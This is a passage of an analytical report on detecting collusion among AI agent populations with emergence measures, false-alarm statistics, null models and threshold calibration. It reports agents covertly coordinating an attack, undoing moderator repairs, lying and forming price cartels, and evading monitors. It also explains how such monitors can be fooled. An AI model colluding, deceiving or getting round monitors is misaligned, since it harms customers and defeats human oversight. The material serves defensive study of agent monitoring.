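*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches to PID. Some researchers defend a positive redundancy in cases like the creatures of habit. According to one theorem in the review, no definition that meets the usual basic conditions can, all at once, give independent sources zero redundancy when the target is a copy of them, keep every term non-negative for three or more sources, and stay the same when the outcomes are relabelled. An operator can fix one definition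 in advance and use it consistently, but a critic could apply another to the same log and sometimes reach a different verdict.

### What is feasible for 10, 100 and 1,000 agents

The table assumes agents with two possible actions. The error limits are for unrelated agents, before any correction for small samples.

| | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PID | No | No | No |
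| Pairs | 45 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| Triplets | 120 | 161,700 | 166 million |
| Rounds for an error in Ψ below 0.1 bits | 65 | 710 | 7,200 |
| O-information without assumptions about the data | About 22,000 rounds for an error below 0.1 bits | No | No |
| O-information assuming normal distributions | Yes | Yes, with well over 100 rounds | Yes, with well over 1,000 rounds |
| Full transition table for effective information | 1,024 rows | No | No |

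With ten agents, an analyst can calculate nearly all the measures except the full PID, given a long enough record. Filming the fish for about eight minutes produced 10,000 observations, but collecting that many from agents that act once a minute would take a week. With 100 agents, it is still practical to calculate Ψ and analyse every pair, and analysing every triplet is manageable.

With 1,000 agents, an operator could calculate Ψ for a chosen macro variable and examine a random sample of pairs. The operator could also group the agents by owner, role or model into about five parts and run a full PID on those, but this would miss any coordination within a part. Computers can handle all of these calculations, but it is harder to get enough data from a period of stable behaviour. On the Hugging Face attackers' message board, roughly 1,200 agents sent only around 60 messages and files each.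 Even if an analyst treated every message as a separate round, there would be less than a hundredth of the data needed for an uncorrected Ψ with a population of that size.

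## How many alarms would be false

An operator still has to decide what to do when a measure is high. Most episodes in a working population are presumably harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

### When harm is rare

Suppose that one episode in 10,000 is harmful and an operator watches a million episodes, 100 of them harmful. The detector has a recall of 45% at a 1% false-alarm rate, like the best probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained on agents' own decisions. It catches 45 harmful episodes and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only one alarm in 223 is correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

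r·b / ( r·b + f·(1 − b) ),

where b is the share of episodes that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate.

If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1% and recall stayed the same, one alarm in 23 would be correct. But a stricter threshold also misses more harmful episodes. Mohsin and Rahman measured a recall of only 24% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so one alarm in 43 would be correct. The table shows how many alarms an operator would have to check for each correct one.

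| Harmful episodes | 45% recall, 1% false alarms | 45% recall, 0.1% false alarms (hypothetical) | 24% recall, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 223 | 23 | 43 |

Operators don't know which row applies to them, because nobody has measured how often real agent populations turn harmful. Whether 223 checks are too many depends on how much work each check takes. With 10,000 episodes a day, the operator in the bottom row would get about 100 false alarms a day and a correct one roughly every other day. That might be manageable if staff could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but not if each alarm needed anything like the six-day investigation that followed the Hugging Face attack.

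In the bottom row, a detector with 45% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0045%, or one in 22,000 harmless episodes, for half its alarms to be correct. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, an operator would have to run about 67,000 harmless episodes without an alarm. Mohsin and Rahman based their 0.1% figure on 3,894 harmless episodes, which implies about four false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.26%.

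### Many pairs and many moments

These figures assume one test per episode, but an analyst who tests every pair of agents for coordination runs far more. The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack form about 719,400 pairs. If all the pairs were harmless and the analyst flagged every pair with a p-value below 0.001, chance alone would produce about 719 false alarms.

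If ten of the agents collude and the test flags all 45 pairs among them, the analyst has a list of about 764 pairs, of which one in 17 is actually colluding. The pattern of flags would help identify the colluders, because chance flags are scattered, with one or two per agent on average, while each colluder appears in at least nine. However, honest agents that react to the same events can also form clusters.

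The simplest correction divides the tolerated chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false flag at 5%, the analyst would have to flag only pairs with a p-value below 0.00000007. A comparison with 1,000 shuffled logs can't produce a p-value below about 0.001, so reaching that threshold would take about 14 million shuffles per pair.

It takes less computation to record the highest score among all pairs in each shuffled log and compare the highest real score with those. A thousand shuffles are then enough for the whole population, but a weak link between two agents will no longer stand out. Mohsin and Rahman use the same principle to search for coalitions. A committee of eight contains 254 possible groups of suspects, with one to seven members each. Their alarm uses the score of the highest-scoring group in each discussion, and they set its threshold using the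 highest scores from honest discussions.

False alarms from repeated checks add up in the same way. If an hourly check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and the errors are independent, 21% of harmless days will include at least one. Rose and colleagues point out that a test repeated for long enough will cross a fixed threshold by chance. The operator therefore needs to limit false alarms per day or per episode, not per check.

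### Honest agents that behave alike

Other high readings are real but have an innocent cause, such as a wholesale price that two honest sellers both follow. If that price is high on half the days and each seller independently follows it on 95% of days, they will make the same choice on 90.5% of days. The mutual information between their choices is then 0.55 bits, slightly more than the 0.53 bits for the two sellers in the opening example.

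An analyst who has recorded the wholesale price can deal with this by calculating the mutual information separately for days when it was high and days when it was low. In symbols, the result is

I(A;B | W) = 0,

where A and B are the two sellers' prices and W is the wholesale price. Once W is known, neither seller's price says anything more about the other's.

The same correction works for daily rhythms, such as all agents being busiest during office hours, because the time of day is easy to record. News is harder to correct for, since agents may learn of an event from a source the analyst doesn't know about.

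The analyst cannot treat a shared base model as another variable of this kind. If every agent runs on the same model in every round, there are no days with a different model to separate out. The agents' behaviour still varies together because they respond to the same inputs in the same way, so the analyst would have to record those inputs. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, list shared training data, prompts, environments and rewards among the reasons agents may act alike without being connected.

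Legitimate teamwork causes another kind of false alarm, in which the detector correctly finds coordination but the coordination is harmless. Riedl's emergence-capacity test was positive for about 32% of harmless groups, and an operator using it as an alarm would have had to investigate all of them. If one group in 10,000 were harmful and harmless groups tested positive at the same rate, only about one alarm in 3,200 would be correct, even if the test caught every harmful group.

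### What null models can remove

A null model prevents false alarms from an innocent cause by keeping that cause's effect in the comparison data. For example, if shuffled logs still contain the effect of a news story, the story will raise the real and shuffled scores alike, so it won't set off an alarm. The table shows which innocent causes each of four null models accounts for.

| Null model | Shared news | Daily rhythm | Shared base model | Legitimate teamwork |
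|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap actions between agents within each round | If it affects all agents alike | If all agents share it | If all agents run on it and get the same inputs | No |
| Shift each agent's record by a random number of rounds | No | No | No | No |
| Shift each agent's record by a random number of whole days | No | Yes | No | No |
| Simulate isolated agents with the same model and inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

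Random shifts are still useful because they preserve the patterns in each agent's own behaviour. Two agents that each change their prices slowly can look related in a short log, and their shifted records will look just as related.

The null model that swaps actions within a round removes the effect of shared news, but it also hides any agreement that every agent follows equally. Suppose four colluding sellers toss a secret coin each morning to decide whether they all charge 10 or 12. Their prices are the same each day, so swapping them changes nothing, and the real log scores no higher than the shuffled ones.

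Swapping agents' names can also produce false alarms. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector that uses these swaps and assumes that honest agents are interchangeable with respect to the outcome. This assumption is reasonable for identical bidders, but in a team with fixed roles, one agent may honestly win all the jobs of a certain kind, and the swap would make its role look like part of a scheme.

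Isolated simulated agents remove the most causes, but someone must decide what information to give them. The silent sellers in Anthropic's pricing game read one another's prices from a public list. If the simulated sellers see a recording of that list, they may match those prices too, and the real sellers will not stand out. If they don't see it, ordinary reactions to the market will look suspicious.

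In the replay test, Denamganaï showed the outsider everything that was public, so the test can detect private codes but not collusion that anyone could read.

Because the choice of null model can change the conclusion, Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to state what their null model preserves and what it destroys. They also ask for matched null models for each population in a comparison, because raw scores can mislead. For example, two sellers that copy each other perfectly share 2 bits if they choose among four equally likely prices, but only 1 bit if they choose between two. In *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) scale scores against a null model instead of dividing them by the entropy. This allowed them to compare data sets in tests on synthetic systems and human brain data.

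None of the four null models includes legitimate teamwork, so comparing scores against them can't rule it out as the cause of an alarm. The only suitable comparison is with the scores of honest teams.

### The wiki records, analysed twice

In October 2026, Murtuza published a statistical analysis of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. It shows how easily a test for coordination can raise false alarms or miss real coordination.

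Murtuza counted the pairs of edits that two different agents made to the same page within a set time, which was 24 hours in the final version. The program then shuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times and repeated the count after each shuffle. If the real count was higher than the shuffled ones, different agents were editing the same page within that time more often than chance would explain.

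The first attempt seemed to find this, with a p-value of about 0.0005. However, before the test began, the program had used the agents' names to discard every pair in which one agent made both edits, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were by different agents.

A page with three edits, by agents A, B and A, shows why this guarantees a positive result. The program drops the pair made up of the first and third edits and keeps the other two pairs, both of which are by different agents. Shuffling the names can give A, A, B or B, A, A, and in each case only one of the two pairs is by different agents. The real order therefore always has the highest possible number of pairs by different agents, whatever the agents did. The test returned a p-value of 1/2,001, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles. Murtuza discovered the error only because the number of pairs by different agents equalled the total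 number of pairs.

The corrected program chose the pairs without using the names. It also left out eight general pages, such as the front page, and agents with fewer than five edits. Of the remaining 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (89%) were by different agents. With 606 agents, two edits picked at random will hardly ever be by the same one, so a high share is not strong evidence of coordination. The shuffled logs had an even higher share. The edits were therefore more clustered within agents than expected by chance (p = 0.001), probably because single agents built up long pages of links in one session. The result was the same when Murtuza included less active agents or required at least ten edits.

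Yet the agents were coordinating. Murtuza classified 4,320 edits, 32% of those analysed, as relay messages, such as confirmed answers or requests for a status update. Also, 53 agents recreated pages that the moderator had deleted. The same statistic had first produced a false finding and then failed to detect real coordination. It probably failed partly because an agent can receive an answer by reading a page, without editing it. Murtuza also warns that with so many agents, the test has little power to detect moderate coordination.

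The eight general pages illustrate the problem of common causes. Including them raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and the share of pairs by different agents to 95%. Many agents edit a front page simply because they arrive there, which is a good reason to exclude it. But on this wiki, excluding it also discarded evidence of real persistence, because agents repeatedly undid the moderator's repairs there.

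The count of relay messages also depends on the search terms. A search for general words such as "message" and "reply" found only 33, because the agents wrote "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed" instead. After rebuilding the search, Murtuza checked a sample of 132 posts that it had flagged, and every one contained at least one of the more reliable terms. This check made false matches less likely but could not measure how many relay messages the search still missed.

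A silent error can also make a population look harmless. Murtuza's program at first linked none of the 5,217 recorded deletions to a page, because page names had a prefix in one file but not in another. After a correction, it linked 3,969. A monitor that reads zero may be broken, so an operator should regularly test it with staged examples of coordination.

### Setting the threshold on honest episodes

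A common way to choose an alarm threshold is conformal calibration, which requires only a set of honest episodes and no theory of how their scores are distributed. For a tolerated false-alarm rate α and m honest episodes, the threshold is the score in position

⌈ (1 − α) · (m + 1) ⌉,

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean "round up". With 999 episodes and a rate of 1%, this is the 990th score. A new honest episode is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and ten of those places are above the threshold, so it has a 1% chance of raising an alarm.

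Lower rates need more data. A rate of 0.1% takes at least 999 honest episodes, and the 0.0045% in the earlier example takes about 22,000.

The guarantee holds only if new honest episodes resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Mohsin and Rahman found that it can fail when only the wording of the instructions changes. They wrote every special instruction in five versions and tested their probe on versions left out of its training. Honest agents given these versions scored higher than expected, and the false-alarm rate exceeded the guaranteed limit.

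They fixed this by calibrating on a version that they had also kept out of the training data, so that the calibration scores shifted in the same way. The false-alarm rate was then 1.0% against a promised 1%, and 5.6% against a promised 5%. The alarm still caught 86% of collusion attempts, although it used the stronger probe, which mostly detects the instruction to collude.

Larger changes in conditions raised the false alarm rate more. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the probe from committee votes to code review, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5%. Moving it from code review to committee votes gave 4.0%. In their experiment with goals trained into the model, a threshold also meant to give 1% flagged 21% of groups trained on honest coordination and 28% of groups with no special training.

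Scores can also shift downwards. When the researchers warned all agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it, false alarms almost disappeared, but recall fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the threshold restored much of the lost recall.

An operator can recalibrate on ordinary traffic without any examples of collusion, as long as that traffic is honest. Suppose ten of the 999 calibration episodes are secretly collusive and have the ten highest scores. The 990th score, which sets the threshold, then belongs to a colluding group, and the alarm won't go off for any future collusion that scores no higher. Ticino's engineers made a similar mistake when they came to treat cartel prices as normal.

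An average can also conceal which honest groups suffer the false alarms. The stronger probe flagged about 5% of the groups whose agents had refused to collude, although its overall false-alarm rate was 1%. In the statistical theory that Rose and colleagues use, a test meets a limit α only if

P(alarm | θ) ≤ α for every harmless situation θ.

A detector that judges solitary agents correctly but often flags honest teams would fail this standard, no matter how many solitary agents the operator added to the calibration set.

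### The missing test of emergence measures

No published study appears to have measured the false-alarm rate of an emergence measure on agent populations labelled as harmful and harmless. Riedl's study included only harmless groups. Ghanem's design comes closer, with mutual information as its main signal and conformal thresholds at 1% and 0.1%, but the experiment has not been run and its results are placeholders.

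Berg and colleagues tested a related measure on groups whose structure they knew. In one experiment, they trained twelve small neural networks in three groups of four, rewarding each network for choosing the same action as the rest of its group. They calculated the mutual information between the internal states of every pair and looked for the division that cut the weakest links. The method recovered the groups they had programmed. In a separate check, it correctly did not identify agents as a group when they acted alike without being connected internally.

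This is encouraging, but none of the groups was harmful, and the method needs access to the agents' internals. In the experiment with twelve networks, the members of a group also received the same target as an input, which could have produced mutual information without interaction. The calculation proposes a division even when a population has no real groups, so Berg and colleagues advise comparing the average strength of the links within the proposed groups with that of the links between them. If the ratio is close to 1, the division should be ignored.

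A proper test would use many populations of perhaps ten agents, because nearly all the measures can be computed at that size. Some populations would fix prices or flood a shared system, in some cases because they were instructed to and in others without instructions. The harmless populations would have the same models, tasks and log lengths as the harmful ones. They would include agents that work alone, agents that all react to the same news, honest teams with a private channel, and agents that refuse to collude.

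The researchers would fix the parts, the macro variable, the timescale and the null model before seeing the results. They would set the threshold on some honest tasks and wordings and test it on others, using only data from before the harm. They should report false alarms separately for each kind of harmless population.

The test also needs a simple baseline, such as a count of messages. Mohsin and Rahman gave a basic classifier only the length and number of messages, the speaking order and the group size. It separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but barely separated them from refusers (0.54). An emergence measure that scored 0.88 against ordinary agents would therefore have done no better than these simple features.

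Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 harmless episodes for each kind of population. That experiment would be large but realistic, since Riedl ran 7,150 games just to choose the group size.

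## Whether a high reading means harm, and comes early enough

A measure with a low false-alarm rate can still be useless if harmful groups don't score high on it, or do so only after the damage has begun. Price fixing is a good test because the harm is easy to define and the patterns are simple enough to score by hand.

### Three cartels

The practical criterion, Ψ, is how much a macro variable predicts about its own future, minus how much each seller predicts about that future. The values below are derived from that formula, not taken from published results, and they assume a log long enough to remove estimation error.

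| Cartel | Macro variable | Predicts about itself | Sellers predict, added up | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sellers copy one price, which alternates between 10 and 12 | The common price | 1 bit | 5 bits | −4 |
| Two sellers' separate bids look random, but the bids differ in odd-numbered tenders and match in even-numbered ones | Whether the bids differ | 1 bit | 0 bits | +1 |
| Five sellers all charge 12 every day | The common price | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

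An alarm triggered by positive values would catch only the pair with the random-looking bids, the least realistic of the three cartels. Two bidders gain little from matching in every other tender, except a record that looks innocent. The five sellers who copy one another, like the ten agents that switched together, score below honest sellers who price at random. The fixed-price cartel scores 0, the same as those honest sellers, because a constant carries no information. Changing the macro variable would not help, since anything calculated from constant prices is also constant.

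Emergence capacity, which can be calculated without a macro variable, is 0, 1 and 0 bits for the three cartels. The first correction by Sas and colleagues would raise the copying sellers' Ψ only to 0.

Bidders who take turns winning also escape detection. Each bidder's own record predicts the next winner, so Ψ is 1 − 2 = −1. If the bidders instead toss a secret coin to choose the winner, one tender's result doesn't help predict the next, and every test based on prediction gives 0.

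The start of a cartel does not produce a positive score either. If five sellers charge 10 for 500 rounds and then 12 for the next 500, Ψ over the whole log is about −4. A lasting rise in wholesale costs would produce the same score.

A synergy alarm can therefore miss the most common forms of price fixing. In the frozen-fish conspiracy, for example, the conspirators kept prices almost constant while costs changed.

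### Reading redundancy as well

Supporters can reply that nobody should rely on synergy alone. Riedl and Rosas want analysts to choose the target on theoretical grounds. An operator could therefore choose a target tied to harm, such as the sellers' profit margin, and track redundancy too. The five copying sellers would then stand out, because each seller's price gives the same 1 bit of information about the next common price.

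The fixed-price cartel would still go undetected. A better sign would be a drop in how much information prices carry about costs. Suppose the wholesale cost is high on half of all days and low on the rest, and competing sellers' prices follow it. Each price then carries 1 bit of information about the cost, which falls to 0 when the sellers fix their price. An analyst who knew the cost could use that drop as an alarm, but the variance screen tests for much the same thing using prices alone.

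Tracking both synergy and redundancy also makes good teams look suspicious. In Riedl's guessing game, each increased the other's benefit by 27%, measured in log-odds of success. An alarm that required both to be high would tend to flag the groups best suited to an honest task. Riedl and Rosas also list ways for designers to raise synergy, such as giving agents different roles, rewarding them jointly and letting each see only part of the situation. Following this advice would move a company's own teams closer to the alarm threshold.

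High redundancy also has harmless causes, mainly that agents sharing a model respond to the same inputs in the same way. Some of it can come from the definition used to calculate it. In *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026), two independent sources that both influence a target have redundancy under several definitions, from 0.068 bits under one to 0.208 bits under MMI. When the two sources are correlated, their synergy under the same two definitions is 0.107 and 0.361 bits. An operator would need a separate threshold for each definition.

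Choosing a target tied to harm also has a drawback, because the operator has to name the harm in advance and so loses the main advantage of a general alarm.

Even when the target is well chosen, the cause of a reading can be unclear. Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in observed data does not establish a cause, and recommend randomised changes. An operator could close the message channel for randomly chosen groups and check whether their scores fall. A fall would show that communication produces the pattern, but the messages could still be about an honest division of labour. Riedl and Rosas rank evidence of emergence in five steps: detection, localisation, causal identification, control and prediction. A group could pass all five without doing anything wrong.

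### Measuring what a group is after

To judge whether a group is dangerous, an operator might do better to ask what the group is trying to achieve. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as an agent if its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that its joint actions rationally pursue a goal, even if no member holds that goal. In one example, a learning system consists of a critic, which tries to predict the reward, and an actor, which picks actions that the critic will score highly. Neither part maximises the reward, but the paper proves that the two together behave like a single agent that does.

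The formal version compares two causal models. The detailed one contains every member of the group, and the simple one puts a single agent in their place. One function, τ, translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, for example five prices into an average. Another, ω, translates interventions, for example a tax on one seller into a change in the whole group's costs. In simplified notation, the simple model is valid if

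P(τ(V) ; y) = P*(V* ; ω(y))

for every intervention y that ω covers. Here V stands for the outcomes in the detailed model and V* for those in the simple one. In words, an analyst who intervenes on the members and then summarises the result must get the same distribution as one who intervenes directly on the imagined single agent.

This test could expose a cartel that keeps its price steady, because it depends on how sellers respond to a change, not on how much their prices vary from day to day. Suppose a tax raises one seller's costs. Independent sellers would each adjust in their own interest, but a cartel maximising its joint profit would respond like one company with five branches and might steer customers to the branches with lower costs.

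Anything can be described as an agent whose goal makes all actions equally good, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in some circumstances. This definition excludes a cartel that holds its price whatever happens.

They tried the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and each citizen weighed a private benefit from pollution against the damage done by the worldwide total. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether a model with five agents, one per country, could predict the new pollution levels. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the levels from before the change.

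| Voting rule | Error of the five-agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the rule with payments, the countries are collective agents by construction, so the remaining error comes from the estimation. The poor result for the random citizen is harder to interpret, because the outcome depends on who is chosen and is difficult to predict under any model. A bad score therefore doesn't prove that a group lacks a goal.

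An operator would need data from many interventions to use the method. Jørgensen and colleagues trained their model on 1,000 simulated interventions and tested it on 500 more. A company could run such experiments on a copy of its own agent population, but a competition authority cannot change sellers' costs at will and would have to wait for events such as a new tax. The models also describe agents that have settled into an equilibrium. They do not naturally cover the period when agents are still learning, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

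Whether a group counts as a single agent also depends on the definition of rationality. Suppose two agents earn 1 point each if both choose 0, 2 points each if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. If each only gives the best response to the other's choice, they can get stuck on 0. A single agent would never choose that outcome, so the pair does not count as one. The pair does count as one if each agent assumes that the other will follow its lead, because both then choose 1. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss groups of language models only as a possible application.

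They also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if each member's policy stays the same whatever changes elsewhere, provided the simple model keeps all the information the members act on. This result could help an operator whose agents follow fixed rules to rule out collective agency, but not harm. For example, five sellers programmed to match the lowest price on a public list meet the condition, but their prices will stay high if they all start high.

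A well-run honest team would also count as a collective agent. The advantage over synergy is that the fitted model includes a goal, which an operator can compare with the one the group was given. The Hugging Face attackers show why that comparison might matter. According to METR, some agents recruited others that had little of their budget left, persuading them to run experiments that put the recruits' own tasks at risk. The recruits' behaviour is much easier to explain as the pursuit of a shared task than of their separate ones.

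### Three meanings of early warning

A signal can count as early if it comes before the harm, before any agent misbehaves, or before a per-agent monitor would detect anything. Whether there was an early signal in the documented cases depends on which of these is meant. Nobody has published emergence scores for the Hugging Face logs or Anthropic's sellers, so the table shows whether any group-level pattern appeared in time.

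| Case | Before the harm? | Before individual misconduct? | Before a per-agent monitor would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Yes, by about two days | No | Probably not, if the monitor could read the agents' reasoning |
| German wiki | Before the surge in June, but not before the first posts | No | Yes for the moderator, no for OpenAI |
| Anthropic's sellers that matched prices silently | No | No clear misconduct to precede | Yes, because no single act looked wrong |

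The claim that a signal can precede harm has the best support. OpenAI's agents were already busy on their main board about two days before the first successful exploit against Hugging Face, early on 11 July. Simply counting messages would have been enough to give a warning, so the case does not show that anyone needed an emergence measure.

The main support for synergy as an early warning comes from physics. In *Synergy as a warning sign of transitions* (2019), Marinazzo, Angelini and colleagues simulated the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. As the pull between neighbours grows stronger, the grid switches from disorder to order at a known critical strength. The researchers measured how much information two magnets gave about a third at 50 settings around this point, with 1,000 runs at each. Synergy peaked while the grid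 was still disordered, whereas redundancy peaked at the transition. Two definitions of synergy gave the same result.

If agent populations behaved in the same way, an operator who added a measure of redundancy to catch copying cartels would catch them late. Synergy peaks before the transition, but an operator can recognise a peak only after it has passed, and one of the four pairs of magnets that Marinazzo and colleagues examined showed no synergy peak. They also held conditions constant at each setting, so the distance between the peak and the transition measures a difference in the strength of the pull, not time, and nothing in a grid of aligned magnets corresponds to harm.

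The evidence from language models doesn't settle whether synergy and redundancy emerge before or after performance does. Riedl notes that they emerge alongside it, which makes the order difficult to establish.

The stronger claim, that a signal can come before any misconduct, does not hold for the Hugging Face attack. According to METR, the agent that started the main board had been probing OpenAI's internal package store for leaks and ways to cheat before it asked others for help. Most of the attackers joined only after the first exploit, so a group-level alarm could still have come before their worst acts.

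Whether a group signal would work better than a per-agent monitor depends on what that monitor can read. Before the message board existed, the agents' reasoning already revealed their plans to cheat. Their actions revealed less, because they posted each message by creating an oddly named folder in the store. The incident can't show which method would have worked better, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring.

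Per-agent checks failed in a real attack that Anderson describes. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and hand them to separate agents. Humans planned the division, so the agents did not start coordinating by themselves, but a group measure might have given the first sign of this kind of attack. By contrast, in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels, and a monitor that read a single agent's messages could have caught much of that.

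The silent sellers show most clearly how the meanings of "early" differ. A population measure could be the only alarm that ever goes off and still come too late for the first customers, because the pattern it detects is the overcharging itself.

Operators also need an effective way to respond to an early warning. When OpenAI replaced the package store on 6 July, it erased the messages agents had left there. Agents were communicating through the new store within about 20 hours of the first new runs. Anderson adds that clearing out such groups without dealing with the cause will favour those with the most persistent goals.

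### An experiment that would decide it

The false-alarm test outlined earlier, with harmful and harmless populations of ten agents, could also measure lead time if the researchers recorded four moments in every run:

- **Group alarm:** the first round in which the emergence measure crosses its threshold, calculated only from the rounds so far.
- **Misconduct:** the first act that reviewers judge to be a breach after reading the full transcripts, without knowing when any alarm went off.
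- **Per-agent alarm:** the first alert from a monitor that judges each agent separately.
- **Harm:** the first of, say, ten consecutive rounds in which the average price is at least 10% above the competitive level.

The agents would be sellers with no instruction to collude. The researchers would open a shared notes file at a random round in half of the runs and keep it closed in the rest. They would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate on harmless runs, because a monitor that goes off more often tends to go off sooner. A harmful run in which a monitor never went off would count as a failure for that monitor. The researchers would run the per-agent monitor twice, once with access to the agents' reasoning and once with only their actions.

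The test would be fair only if collusion developed slowly. Ψ needs about 65 rounds of data for ten agents, but Anthropic's sellers with a private channel had fixed their prices by the third round. In a game that fast, Ψ could not warn of collusion before it began, whatever the threshold. The researchers could slow the collusion by letting agents write in the file only once every 50 rounds.

About 200 harmful runs would be enough to tell whether the group alarm comes first in 60% of cases or only half. Sellers colluded in 4 of the 15 pricing runs by Huang and colleagues, and at that rate, getting 200 harmful runs would take about 750 runs with the file open. If the group alarm usually came before the harm but after the first misconduct, it could still limit the damage, but it would usually be too late to warn of that misconduct. If it beat only the monitor that cannot read the agents' reasoning,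 an operator who can read that reasoning would gain little from it, while an outside authority without that access might gain a great deal.

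## Who could run population monitoring, and whether rules would do more

An outside authority can use a population measure only if it has the population's records, which are usually split among several companies. Reid and colleagues call this problem the population-scale monitoring gap. An organisation may see everything its own agents do and still miss the wider pattern they are part of.

Suppose four companies each run one AI agent as a seller on the same marketplace. Each company can read its own agent's reasoning, but an agent that matches a public price does nothing unusual. The marketplace has all four price records but not the reasoning behind them. If the agents also trade on a second marketplace, neither has a complete log.

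How hard it is to close the gap depends on who governs the agents. A company that owns them all can collect the logs itself, as OpenAI could have done with its test agents. When several companies bring agents to a shared platform, the operator can monitor them if its terms require the companies to hand over data. In open environments, no operator sits between the agents, so nobody can see the whole population. Volunteers could pool what they each see, but Reid and colleagues describe the methods for this as early-stage.

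Pooled logs are useful only if investigators can recognise the same agent in different companies' logs, which requires a shared system of identities. Reid and colleagues also recommend a log that nobody can alter without being noticed, in which each company signs its own entries. The signature stops a company from later denying that it wrote an entry, though it doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

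### What each party could see and do

| Party | What it can observe | What it usually lacks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, outputs, reasoning and internals of models on its own servers | Agents that run on other developers' models | Stop its own tests, suspend customers, retrain a model |
| Cloud provider | Computing use and network traffic | The purpose of the traffic | Slow down or close accounts |
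| Marketplace | Every offer, bid and sale on its site | Reasoning, costs and sales elsewhere | Enforce its terms, delay trades, suspend sellers |
| Regulator | Public prices, and any records it has the legal power to demand | A live view of most markets | Fine companies, order changes to a market |
| Outside researcher | Public pages and prices | Private records | Publish findings |

Model developers have the richest data. If the four sellers all run on one developer's model, the developer could compare them and find what they have in common. But it would be searching its customers' business records for evidence against them, which its contracts may forbid. It would also be unable to monitor any seller that switched to another developer's model.

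A marketplace operator is better placed to notice price fixing. In an example from Reid and colleagues, the operator watches for matching price rises and automatically suspends the sellers involved. Reid and colleagues want the platform's terms to require data sharing, because companies profit when their agents collude and have no reason to volunteer evidence. The operator may also have little incentive to act, since a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale can earn more when prices are high.

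The operator also needs to know which of its visitors are agents. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity disagree about whether an agent that acts for a user must identify itself to the site. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest agrees with Amazon that it must, but proposes that the user decide on whose behalf an agent acts and the platform decide where it may act.

Regulators have the strongest powers but often depend on insiders for evidence. In 2016 the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion, but one member, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar offer for AI agents, in which the first to report a scheme and supply its logs would escape the penalty. There is no evidence that any agent in the Hugging Face attack tried to report the others, although nobody had offered a reward for doing so.

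Outside researchers can only publish their findings. The volunteers who exposed the German wiki had its page histories, but they could not stop the agents or make OpenAI release its records.

### Detection by the agents themselves

Agents could also watch for collective behaviour without handing their logs to anyone. O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke (2017), in *Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems*, describe an early design called DETect. It relies on the fact that a collective pattern often changes conditions for each member. In a traffic jam, for example, a car's speed starts to depend much more on the car in front. The method has three steps:

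1. Each agent uses statistical tests to choose which of its own properties, and which features of its surroundings, to track.
2. It follows the relationship between them and looks for a significant change.
3. The agents compare results, and if enough of them experienced a similar change at the same time, they report an emergent event.

O'Toole's thesis *Decentralised detection of emergence in complex adaptive systems* (2016) tested the method on simulations of flocking, traffic, and pedestrians walking in opposite directions. The method detected the start of emergent behaviour in all three, but the end of it only in the traffic and pedestrian simulations. An operator who has imposed restrictions needs to detect the end to know when to lift them. *A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection* (2024) treats the same task as finding the moment when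 the pattern in a stream of data changes, and suggests that cars could report jams that fixed roadside sensors miss.

DETect suits congestion and accidental feedback loops better than collusion, because it relies on agents to report what they notice. Drivers want to know about a jam, but colluding sellers who noticed that their market had changed would have a strong incentive not to report it. One owner can also rig a vote among agents by registering many of them. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

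### Monitoring in stages

Whoever runs the monitoring can't examine every group closely. A realistic system would screen the whole population with a statistic that takes little compute, run a more demanding test on the groups it flags, and leave the remaining cases to people.

| Stage | Examples | Main cost | What an alarm could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
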